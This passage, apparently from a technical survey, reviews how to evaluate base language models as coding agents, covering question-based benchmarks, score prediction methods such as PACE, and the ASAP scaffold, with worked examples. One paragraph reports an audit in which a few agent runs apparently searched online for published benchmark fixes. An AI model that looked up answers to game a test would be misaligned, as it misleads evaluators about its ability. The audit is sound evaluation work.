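The stricter questions ranked the models about as well as the older ones. Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.87 for the stricter questions built from DeepSWE and 0.90 for those built from SWE-bench Verified itself. On the same ten models, *APTBench* reached 0.88 with its software questions and 0.90 with its research questions. Ten models are too few to separate such similar values. The main advantage of Patch MCQ is that a correct answer means the model chose the one edit that passes the tests. But it takes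 more work to build, because someone has to run the tests on every candidate.

### Writing the whole repair at once

Another test omits the answer options and most of the run. The evaluator gives the model an issue and the file containing the bug, perhaps after a few solved examples. The model writes a complete patch, which the benchmark's tests then check. Qin, Xi and colleagues used this single-pass setup to produce wrong options for their fix-choosing task. They collected patches from several language models and kept the ones that failed.

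Single-pass repair is attractive for a base model because it needs no tool calls, and any patch that passes the tests counts as correct, even if it differs from the reference. But the evaluator has already found the right file, and the model can't test its patch. A model that wrote the agent's first edit to `pager.py` would fail without a chance to correct it.

Yu and colleagues similarly object that such tests don't measure the ability to keep track of a repository as it changes over many steps. A single-pass score also shouldn't appear beside an agent score merely because both use SWE-bench issues. For example, the 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) is for a post-trained model, and a base model's single-pass result would measure something quite different.

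### Recovery from the model's own mistakes

Questions made from a run can include a mistake, as the planning question on the pager bug does. But the recorded agent made the mistake, and it always recovered, because the developers kept only successful runs.

Several of the *APTBench* developers later made a similar criticism of static questions and ran base models as agents instead. In those runs, Qin, Huang and colleagues measured how often a model made another valid edit after a failed test. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 did so 32% and 28% of the time. Their post-trained versions, which worked in a different setup, did so 64% and 57% of the time. A base model might choose option B in the planning question every time but usually fail to make the second edit when run as an agent.

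## Predicting agent scores from other benchmarks

An agent that repairs software has to follow instructions, plan, read long files and write code. Benchmarks that take little compute already test most of these abilities separately. If agent success depends on the same abilities, a formula fitted to models with known scores on both kinds of test could estimate a new model's agent score without running it as an agent. This requires only that the benchmark scores rise and fall with the agent score from one model to the next, so the questions don't have to resemble agent work the way those in *APTBench* do.

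### Three components and an S-shaped curve

The idea goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected the scores of 77 base models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so a few numbers per model could summarize all its scores.

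Ruan and colleagues found these numbers by principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, the second captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explained about 97%. Based on the weights, they interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the method as setting a model's capabilities equal to these components.

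The second step fits a curve from the components to the score of interest:

agent score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

S₁ to S₃ are a model's components, and the fit determines the weights β and the constant α. A further scaling factor came out as 1 in most experiments. σ is S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. The predicted score is 5% when the sum in brackets is −3, 27% when it is −1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

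Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They held out the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the formula to the rest. It predicted the held-out models' scores accurately, even though they were more than 10 points above the others. HumanEval had a large weight in the fitted formula for both benchmarks.

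This is a harder test than predicting a model in the middle of the range, but it uses very few held-out models. HumanEval scores in the set also varied widely, from 0% for Dolly v2 to about 90% for GPT-4, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly.

The models tested as agents were all instruction-tuned, such as Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, and their benchmark scores came from the same versions, so no base model's score entered the agent predictions. Ruan and colleagues did use base models for other predictions, for example of how well larger ones would solve GSM8K problems when prompted to reason step by step, but that is not an agent task. They caution that their laws mainly suit the study of post-training and don't carry over directly to decisions about pre-training.

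### Later forecasts and larger score tables

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different measures predict a benchmark score. It fits curves to older models and tests them on newer ones, using 38 models in all. The root mean square error was 6.8 points for predictions from the first principal component of the other benchmarks, 8.0 from Elo ratings (which come from people voting between two models' answers), 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date.

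Other benchmarks were therefore the best guide, but all six benchmarks in that check consisted of questions or short instructions. The step to agents came afterwards and relied on Elo ratings. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. (The 73.4% reported for MiMo-V2-Flash falls between the two forecasts.)

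The gap between the forecasts reflects the effect of the scaffold, which no formula based only on a model's other scores can capture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. A fitted formula therefore predicts performance with a particular scaffold, or with whatever mixture of scaffolds produced the scores it was fitted to.

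*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks, some of them agent benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the rest from two numbers per model and two per benchmark, plus an average level for each. When they hid half of a model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. They also adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues to the same data and got an error of 5.9, though they note that it was designed for data with few missing scores.

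They then predicted scores for 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and a few known scores from each new model. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the known scores counted as predictions with zero error.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses the case where even individual answers are scarce. It predicts a model's score on a task the model has never attempted, using the model's answers to other tasks and other models' answers to that task.

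### How *PACE* selects 100 questions

A few of a benchmark's questions may carry most of its useful information, so *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, July 2026) selects individual questions instead of using whole benchmarks. It tested 14 models on 19 benchmarks that cost little to run and on four agent benchmarks. The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, GAIA, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose software issues include images) and SWT-Bench (where an agent writes tests that expose a bug). All agent runs used the OpenHands scaffold, so the scores don't reflect differences between scaffolds.

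For each agent benchmark the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the models' scores on all 44,238 cheap questions in a table, with one row per model.
2. For each question, compute the rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their agent scores. Ignore the sign, so that a question which only the weaker agents answer correctly also counts as informative.
3. Compute each question's leverage, which measures how much it contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across the whole table.
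4. Fill part of a budget of 100 questions with those that have the highest rank correlation, and the rest with those that have the highest product of correlation and leverage.
5. Fit a linear formula to each part and take a weighted average of the two predictions.

Leverage is calculated from a singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. Every question has a coefficient in each main pattern, and its leverage is the sum of the squared coefficients. A question with coefficients 0.03 and 0.04 in two patterns has a leverage of 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025. If its rank correlation is 0.8, the product in step 4 is 0.002. The correlation is high for questions that happen to match one agent benchmark. Leverage doesn't depend on the agent benchmark, so it is higher for questions that distinguish models in general.

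### A small regression by hand

Suppose there is a single cheap score instead of 100 questions, and four invented models have taken both tests.

| Model | Cheap score | Agent score | Prediction from all four models | Prediction with the model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 32 | 36.7 |
| B | 50 | 42 | 40 | 39.1 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 48 | 47.1 |
| D | 70 | 54 | 56 | 60.7 |

The average cheap score is 55 and the average agent score is 44. Least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two deviations from average, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the cheap score:

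slope = (15 × 14 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 15 × 10) / (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) = 400 / 500 = 0.8

The line must pass through the average scores, so the constant is 44 − 0.8 × 55 = 0. A new model with a score of 65 on the other benchmark gets a predicted agent score of 52.

Every prediction in the fourth column is off by 2 points, but the line was fitted to the same four models it predicts. In leave-one-out testing, the evaluator fits the line to three models and predicts the fourth model's score. Without D, the slope is 1.0 and the constant is −9.3, which gives a prediction of 60.7 for D, 6.7 points too high. The average error across the four models is 4.8 points, more than twice the error in the first fit.

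The risk of overfitting is much greater with 100 questions and 13 models, because a formula with more weights than models can match all of their scores exactly. Song and colleagues showed this with Lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and sets their weights at once. Its average error was 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to and 5.7 on models left out. The error of *PACE* rose less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points, because it evaluates each question separately, condenses the chosen scores into a few components and penalises large weights.

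Song and colleagues also allow for noise in the agent scores, since a model's average on 500 software issues would differ slightly on another 500. They draw 300 random samples of the agent tasks, with replacement, and fit the formula to the averages from all 300. Without this step, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points, and the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Such a large change from a technical refinement suggests that 14 models are too few to support firm conclusions.

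### How accurate the predictions are

Song and colleagues left out each of the 14 models in turn, selected the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the agent score of the model left out. They fitted a separate formula to predict which of two models is the better agent.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
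| GAIA | 5.77 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 points | 0.81 | 84% |

At the listed prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 (500 tasks at $1.19 each), whereas most of the cheap questions cost less than a cent each. Song and colleagues estimate that *PACE* also costs about a hundredth as much as running a random sample of the agent tasks that gives the same accuracy. Its average error was 4.0 points with 25 questions and 3.3 with 400.

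The 2.09-point error for SWE-bench Verified is probably the least impressive result in the table, though it looks like the best. Lasso's error there was only 2.82 points, even though its predictions barely matched the true order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.15). The 14 scores must lie close together, which keeps even a poor formula's error small and also weakens correlations.

Leaving out one model at a time is also a weak test of whether the formula works for new models. Eleven of the 14 have a relative from the same developer in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. When one of these is left out, the formula has usually been fitted to a very similar model. Leaving out all of a developer's models together would better match the case of a team with a new model. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a different architecture or kind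 of training.

They report their figures without error bars. They also used held-out models to tune the balance between the two sets of questions, and if the same models also produced the final scores, the true error is somewhat higher than reported.

### Why visual puzzles predict bug fixing

SWE-bench Verified consists of text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it involve images. Of these, 34 came from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from screenshots, and 29 from VisualPuzzles. Song and colleagues also label VisualWebBench as a test of information retrieval, and its 34 questions are the only retrieval questions among the 100. Only 7 of the 100 test code generation. Just 25 of the questions selected for SWE-bench Multimodal involve images, although its issues contain them.

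The selection for SWT-Bench is even odder. Of its 100 questions, 56 come from PlanBench, a planning test, and 44 include images. None are coding questions, even though SWT-Bench requires agents to write software tests, which are themselves code.

Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already handle the coding questions, so those questions can't separate them. This is surely part of the reason. A question that every model solves can't correlate with anything, even if agents depend heavily on the skill it tests. The selection therefore reflects where these particular models differ and leaves out skills they all share.

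Image questions may also predict bug fixing because some of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If these models scored at or near zero on questions with images, those questions would partly separate models that accept images from models that don't. Most of the models that accept images come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If these are also the better agents, image questions would predict bug fixing even if visual skill contributed nothing to it.

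Some questions will also match agent scores by luck. If 6 of 13 models answer a question correctly, and which 6 is pure chance, there are 1,716 possible groups. The question has the strongest correlation it can have if the group is either the 6 best agents or the 6 worst. If all 44,238 questions were like this, about 52 would reach that maximum by accident, enough to fill half the budget. This is a reason to distrust the list of selected questions as a description of what agents need. It isn't a reason to dismiss the accuracy figures, because real answers aren't random and leave-one-out testing would expose a formula that relied mainly on luck.

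Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about a correlation of 0.99 in their table between a test of professional work and a test of web search. The correlation is based on five frontier models, and they attribute it to this sample because the stronger models tended to do better at everything.

Song and colleagues present their selected questions as evidence of which skills each agent benchmark demands. The selections can't support that, although the predictions may still be useful. Someone choosing between released models, all broadly similar to the 14, needs only a correlation that continues to hold. A team choosing training data needs questions that measure causes of agent success, because training can break the correlation. Adding thousands of visual puzzles may raise the predicted score for SWE-bench Verified without improving bug fixing, and adding recorded software runs may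 improve bug fixing without changing results on the puzzles. Song and colleagues mention that a developer could deliberately train on the selected questions, but a team could cause the same problem without knowing what the questions are.

### From released models to base checkpoints

Song and colleagues suggest using *PACE* to monitor checkpoints during training, but they didn't test this. All 14 models they used were released and post-trained, and both the agent scores and the scores on other benchmarks came from those versions. Using the formula on a base checkpoint would extend it beyond such models, which raises several difficulties.

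The most obvious problem with applying the formula to base models is the form of the questions. Of the 100 questions selected for predicting GAIA scores, 26 come from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions. A base model may not have been trained to do that, so the formula could underrate it. A text-only base model couldn't attempt most of the questions selected for SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could leave such questions out or add solved examples, but then the fitted weights would no longer apply.

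A base checkpoint may also score well below all 14 models, where a straight line fitted to strong models can be badly wrong. The questions may suit it poorly too. For example, coding questions that every finished model answers correctly are useless for ranking finished models, but they might separate early checkpoints very well.

Post-training may account for part of the correlation. A developer who invests heavily in it probably improves both a model's answers to short questions and its work as an agent. Among released models, the score on short questions therefore partly reflects the post-training that shaped the agent score. A base checkpoint has had no post-training, so the correlation could be weaker for base checkpoints even if the questions were perfectly suitable.

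Two candidate datasets may produce checkpoints whose eventual agent scores differ by a point or two. An average prediction error of 3.8 points is too large to tell them apart, unless the errors for closely related checkpoints cancel.

A proper test would score base checkpoints on questions that base models can answer, then give every checkpoint the same post-training and run it as an agent in the same scaffold. The researchers would select the questions and fit the weights again, holding out whole model families to measure the error. This would take far more compute than reusing published scores, but a team would have to do it only once for each post-training recipe, and could then apply the formula to later checkpoints of the same kind with little compute.

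## Running the base model in a real environment

An evaluator has to run a base model as an agent to see what it does when a test fails or a search finds nothing, because a score predicted from other benchmarks doesn't show this. When Qin, Xi and colleagues released *APTBench* in October 2025, they wrote that running base models as agents was not feasible, because the models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn work, and because agent benchmarks assume a post-trained model.

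A year later, eight of the nine *APTBench* developers published a method for running a base model in a real environment. Qin, Huang and colleagues call it ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). It changes the scaffold without changing the model's weights, so that an agent run becomes a document for the model to continue.

### How ASAP works

The base model receives plain text. There is no system prompt and no chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's messages from a model's replies. A run goes as follows:

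1. The text opens with the task and the first three steps of another model's run on the same task. The evaluator picks the run at random from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, all post-trained. Every base model gets the same three steps, and Qin, Huang and colleagues checked that they don't contain the fix.
2. The base model writes the next step in one completion. The thought is ordinary text under a Markdown heading, and the action stands between XML tags. Generation stops at the closing tag, so the model can't go on to invent a result.
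3. The scaffold executes the action, appends the real result between observation tags, and requests another step.
4. If the model submits before it has edited a source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one file needs an edit. If the model repeats an action, the scaffold skips the repeat and adds a hint to try something else. Each hint appears only once, and the same failure a second time ends the run.
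5. Otherwise the run ends when the model submits, or after 30 steps.

For the pager bug, we need a slightly longer run than before. In the original run, the third action was already an edit, so borrowing three steps would give the model a fix (and a faulty one). Suppose instead that the other agent listed the folder, searched for "page" and then opened `pager.py`. The log below starts with the last borrowed step.

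```
  ## Thinking
  The search points to pager.py, so I'll read it.

  <bash>
  cat pager.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  def page_count(total, per_page):
      return total // per_page + 1
  </observation>

  ## Thinking
  For 20 results this gives 3 pages. It should round up.

  <bash>
  sed -i 's|total // per_page + 1|(total + per_page - 1) // per_page|' pager.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  </observation>

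  ## Thinking
  Now I'll run the tests.

  <bash>
  pytest tests/test_pager.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  FAILED test_empty_search: assert 0 == 1
  </observation>
```

The base model wrote the second and third thoughts and commands. It now has to deal with a failure that it caused itself.

Borrowing three steps also takes up much less context than showing complete example runs. The scaffold cuts each borrowed observation to 3,000 characters, so the prefix usually needs only a few thousand tokens. That makes ASAP just about usable on a checkpoint with an 8,000-token context. But later observations can be up to 100,000 characters long, roughly 25,000 tokens, and a single observation of that length would exceed the checkpoint's context.

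### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Qin, Huang and colleagues let the model choose its words partly at random (a temperature of 0.7) and ran every task eight times. They summarise the runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n runs solved a task, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

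If a model solves a task in 2 of 8 runs, its estimated pass@1 is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them include only failures, so its estimated pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

Putting the observed 25% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead of counting gives 68% for four attempts, but this shortcut consistently gives too low a result, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Suppose the model's true chance of success per run is 25%, so that the true pass@4 is 68%. The number of successes will vary between sets of eight runs. Averaged over all possible sets, the counting formula gives 68% and the shortcut gives 61%.

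A model can get a high pass@k by succeeding only occasionally, so Qin, Huang and colleagues also count the tasks that a model solved in all eight runs. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 25% on 100 tasks. If one solves the same 25 tasks in every run and no others, its pass@8 is 25% and its all-runs count is 25. If the other solves every task in two of its eight runs, its pass@8 is 100% and its all-runs count is zero.

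*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, generalizes the all-runs measure to the chance that k attempts all succeed, estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n runs. With 2 successes in 8 runs, the estimate for two attempts is 1/28, or about 4%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the share of tasks solved in every run as a direct measure of reliability. Requiring success in all eight runs is strict, since a model that solves a task 90% of the time would meet that standard only 43% of the time.

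Researchers disagree about whether a base model's pass@k limits what training can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k at large k as the boundary of a model's reasoning ability, and reports that base models already find correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. If training only makes such answers more frequent, a task the base model never solves will stay unsolved. But *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in tool use, agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled further ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, mostly because they made better use of the information they retrieved. Evaluators shouldn't treat a base agent's pass@8 as a ceiling on what training can achieve, because such a ceiling may not exist and eight attempts would be far too few to find it.

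### Six base models

Qin, Huang and colleagues first tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified with two common scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, adapted in the same way. The columns headed "all 8" show how many of the 500 tasks a model solved in every run.

| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1 | pass@8 | All 8 | OpenHands pass@1 | pass@8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% | 60.8% | 70 |
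| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% | 61.8% | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% | 55.4% | 51 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% | 44.8% | 11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 0 |

These are real repairs that pass hidden tests, so the claim that testing this way was not feasible no longer holds for these models. But the models were inconsistent. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved about a quarter of the tasks at least once but didn't solve any of them in every run. Even MiMo-V2.5, which solved 297 tasks at least once, solved only 82 in all eight runs.

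The ranking changes with the scaffold. MiMo leads with SWE-agent and Qwen3.5-35B leads with OpenHands, and the bottom two models also swap places. The rank correlation between the two scaffolds is still about 0.89, since both swaps involve models with similar scores. The gaps between scores are less stable than the ranking. Qwen3.5-35B beats the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 12 points with SWE-agent but by 6 with OpenHands, so the estimated gain from using a larger model depends on the scaffold.

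Scaffolds also affect the scores of post-trained models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three such models with three scaffolds each, and the gaps between the best and worst scaffold were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. In ASAP, changing the scaffold changed the six base models' scores by 0.2 to 11.1 points. But the post-trained models solved 84% to 98% of their tasks, so their scores had little room to vary, and the comparison doesn't establish that base models are more sensitive to the scaffold.

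The other two benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching.

| Base model | Terminal-Bench pass@1 | pass@8 | All 8 | BrowseComp-Plus pass@1 | pass@8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 25.8% | 41.6% | 10 | 29.4% | 46.5% | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26.7% | 44.9% | 11 | 26.3% | 43.0% | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8% | 30.3% | 10 | 20.5% | 34.9% | 54 |
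| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 33.7% | 6 | 23.3% | 37.5% | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.8% | 20.2% | 5 | 17.4% | 32.9% | 29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.5% | 20.2% | 4 | 14.6% | 30.7% | 20 |

MiMo and Qwen3.5-35B score highest in every evaluation, and Qwen3-30B and Gemma score lowest. GLM-4.5 is behind Qwen3.5-9B on software tasks but ahead of it on research questions, so the software scores are a poor guide to which of the two is the better research agent. The gap between weaker and stronger models is also smaller on research questions. The best pass@1 is about twice the worst on both research benchmarks, whereas on SWE-bench Verified it is five times the worst with SWE-agent and nearly ten times with OpenHands.

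### How much the format and the borrowed steps help

ASAP gives a base model a lot of help, so its scores may reflect that help rather than the model's ability. Qin, Huang and colleagues varied two parts of ASAP on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.33% | 13% | 14.67% | 30% |
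| Markdown only | 21.67% | 35% | 30.67% | 47% |
| XML only | 27.00% | 38% | 38.00% | 52% |
| Markdown thoughts, XML actions | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

A missing quotation mark or bracket can make a whole JSON message unreadable. Qin, Huang and colleagues suggest that Markdown allows natural reasoning, while XML tags clearly mark where an action starts and ends.

The borrowed steps matter less than the format, but they still matter.

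| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 41% | 28.00% | 46% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 43% | 32.00% | 53% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

About a quarter of Qwen's score and a third of MiMo's depend on the prefix. Qin, Huang and colleagues reply that every model receives the same prefix and that MiMo stays ahead at every length. That is true, but MiMo's lead grows from 4 points to 9, and with only two models the unchanged order is weak evidence. The prefix does make the comparison fairer in one way, because no model fails merely for not knowing how to begin.

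A harder problem is that the prefix may lead the model to the right part of the code as well as showing it what a step looks like. In the pager log, the other agent had already found and opened the faulty file. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could take the steps from an unrelated task instead. Any drop in the score would be an estimate of how much the navigation had helped. Without such a test, ASAP's scores measure how well a model fixes a bug more than how well it finds one.

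The choice of steps seems to matter little. Qin, Huang and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, produce a second set of prefixes for the same 100 tasks. Pass@1 rose by 1 point for Qwen and 2.33 points for MiMo, while pass@3 fell by 2 and 3 points respectively. These changes are all well within the range expected by chance for 100 tasks.

Longer prefixes would probably raise the scores further, but in early trials with more than three steps, some prefixes revealed parts of the correct fix. Three steps is a compromise for SWE-bench Verified and won't be right for every task. On a bug as small as the pager bug, an efficient agent starts editing at the third step, so an evaluator should check each prefix for parts of the fix rather than rely on its length.

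The effect of the hints is harder to assess, because Qin, Huang and colleagues varied the format and the prefix but not the hints. Being told to edit a source file is useful information on a benchmark where every solution is an edit, and a hint gives a second chance to a model that would have given up. They argue in defence that the hints contain nothing specific to the task and that the scaffold never edits anything for the model. An evaluator can account for the hints fairly easily by recording each one and reporting a second score that counts runs with a hint as failures. The model's unaided score would be at or above this second score, since some of those runs might have recovered without a hint.

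Models might also cheat by looking up the published fix online. Qin, Huang and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 runs, 4,000 per model, and found attempts to use the network in 144. Only 17 of those runs seemed to include a search for a solution. Qwen3-30B had the most, with 9. Even if all 9 succeeded only because of the lookup, they would inflate its pass@1 by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The audit can't detect whether a model memorised a fix during pre-training, which is more plausible than a lookup when the benchmark is built from public code.

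### Nine checkpoints of one training run

As well as comparing finished base models, Qin, Huang and colleagues used SWE-agent and SWE-bench Verified to follow their own 30-billion-parameter model through its five stages of pre-training. They tested the final checkpoint of every stage and, for the first four stages, a checkpoint two-thirds of the way through. For comparison, they tracked the model's average score on their usual benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

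| Stage | New in this stage | ASAP pass@1 at two-thirds | At the end | Change | Change in usual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | general text, 8,000-token context | | | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | better text, questions, instructions | 9.42% | 10.15% | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | agent runs, 32,000-token context | 22.95% | 27.30% | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 128,000-token context | 28.85% | 29.95% | +1.10 | −0.13 |
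| 5 | 256,000-token context | | 30.65% | | |

In the last third of stage 3, the agent score rose by more than 4 points while scores on the usual benchmarks barely improved. The reverse happened in stage 2, which makes sense because the text added in that stage resembles the usual benchmarks. A gain of about a point may be mostly luck.

Stage 3 added agent runs and a longer context together, but the timing of the gain gives a small clue about which mattered. Three-quarters of the rise from 10.15% to 27.30% came in the first two-thirds of the stage. The context length stayed constant during the remaining 4.35-point gain, so the switch to a longer context can't explain that part directly, although further practice on long texts might. Training a copy of the stage-2 model on equally long texts without agent runs would separate the two causes.

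Qin, Huang and colleagues compared the logs of 4,000 runs per checkpoint, matched by task and by borrowed steps. From stage 1 to stage 2, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%. The model also opened relevant files more often, but it edited and tested code only a little more. Stage 2 therefore mainly taught the model to operate the scaffold, probably because of the instruction data.

In stage 3 the model began to work like an agent. It tested its code in 66% of runs, edited source files by itself in 43%, and got stuck in loops much less often. Usable code changes rose from 36% to 64% of runs, which accounts for a little more than half of the improvement in solved runs. The rest came from better changes. Among runs with a usable change, the share solved rose from 28% after stage 2 to 43% after stage 3.

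Stages 4 and 5 brought small gains in most of these behaviours and no new pattern. SWE-bench Verified may not require a 128,000-token context when a run stops after 30 steps, so this test is a poor guide to whether the last two stages were worth their cost.

A developer can use these results to decide what training data to add, which a single score doesn't allow. If most tool calls are invalid, adding more instruction data is sensible. If tool calls are valid but few runs contain an edit, recorded agent runs are more likely to help. However, the evaluation is resource-intensive. Running each of 500 tasks eight times, with up to 30 steps per run, can require 120,000 completions and 4,000 working environments per checkpoint.

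### Two models that fail differently

Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 score similarly, but their failures need different remedies. The table breaks down the 300 runs of each model that Qin, Huang and colleagues examined on the 100 tasks used for the format test.

| | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99 | 126 |
| Wrong or unusable code change | 128 | 73 |
| No code change | 73 | 101 |
| Stopped for repeating an action | 9 | 24 |
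| Failed changes that broke something else | 44 | 20 |
| Failed changes that left the product's code untouched | 19 | 5 |
| Median size of a failed change | 16 lines | 11 lines |

Qwen readily makes changes, but they are often wrong. It tends to edit at the wrong level of the program, implement only part of the requested change, or change more than it should. On the pager bug, it might hide the empty third page in the search page's layout without fixing the faulty formula. MiMo's changes are smaller and more often right, but it tends to keep exploring without changing anything. On the same bug, it might search for every use of the word "page" until it ran out of steps.

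If MiMo had produced a change in every run, and the additional changes had been correct as often as the ones it did produce, it would have solved 63% of its runs instead of 42%. That estimate is surely too high, because MiMo probably got stuck on the harder tasks. Still, it suggests that MiMo has most to gain from producing a change more often. Qin, Huang and colleagues recommend training data in which an agent explores briefly, forms a hypothesis and commits to an edit. For Qwen, they recommend pairs that contrast a small, correct fix with a broad or misplaced one. They propose making these pairs by letting a model continue a run several times from the same point and grading the results.

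Both models also often fail to submit their work. In the full set of runs on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen submitted explicitly in only 21% of runs and MiMo in 27%, yet they solved 34% and 38%. More than a third of Qwen's successful runs must therefore have ended without a submission, with the scaffold grading whatever code the model had left. Both models would have scored much lower if the scaffold had graded only submitted work.

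### Starting without borrowed steps

Yu and colleagues provide the best reason to doubt the whole approach. In October 2026, they also ran base models on SWE-bench Verified, but started them with only the task description.

| Base model | Solved from a cold start | Solved by its post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
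| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Five of the six models solved nothing, so the test couldn't rank them. Only Qwen3.5-35B scored above zero, and its post-trained version is only the fourth best. Yu and colleagues call the result misleading and think Qwen3.5-35B's score reflects familiarity with agent formats more than coding ability. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) also consider agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training, and they compare their models after short, identical fine-tuning in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*.

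The suspicion about Qwen has some support. In its model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen states that it trained the control tokens of its chat format into the model, although the model is "pre-trained only" and not meant for direct conversation. If a base model has been trained on such text, an agent's log is likely to be closer to its training data.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Qwen3.5-35B is the only model that both tested without borrowed steps, and it scored similarly, with 20.2% in one and 24% (on 100 tasks) in the other. Qin, Huang and colleagues didn't test the models that scored zero. A better format might raise those models' scores, just as the change from JSON raised Qwen's from 4% to 33%. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro in ASAP would be the most informative next experiment. If it scored well below Qwen3.5-9B, familiarity with the format would be the main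 influence on the ranking even after all of ASAP's help.

ASAP mainly tests present behaviour, so a failure to predict how models rank after post-training also counts less against it. Qin, Huang and colleagues found that four of their models kept the same order after identical light fine-tuning, but they treat this as a consistency check, not as proof that ASAP predicts later performance.

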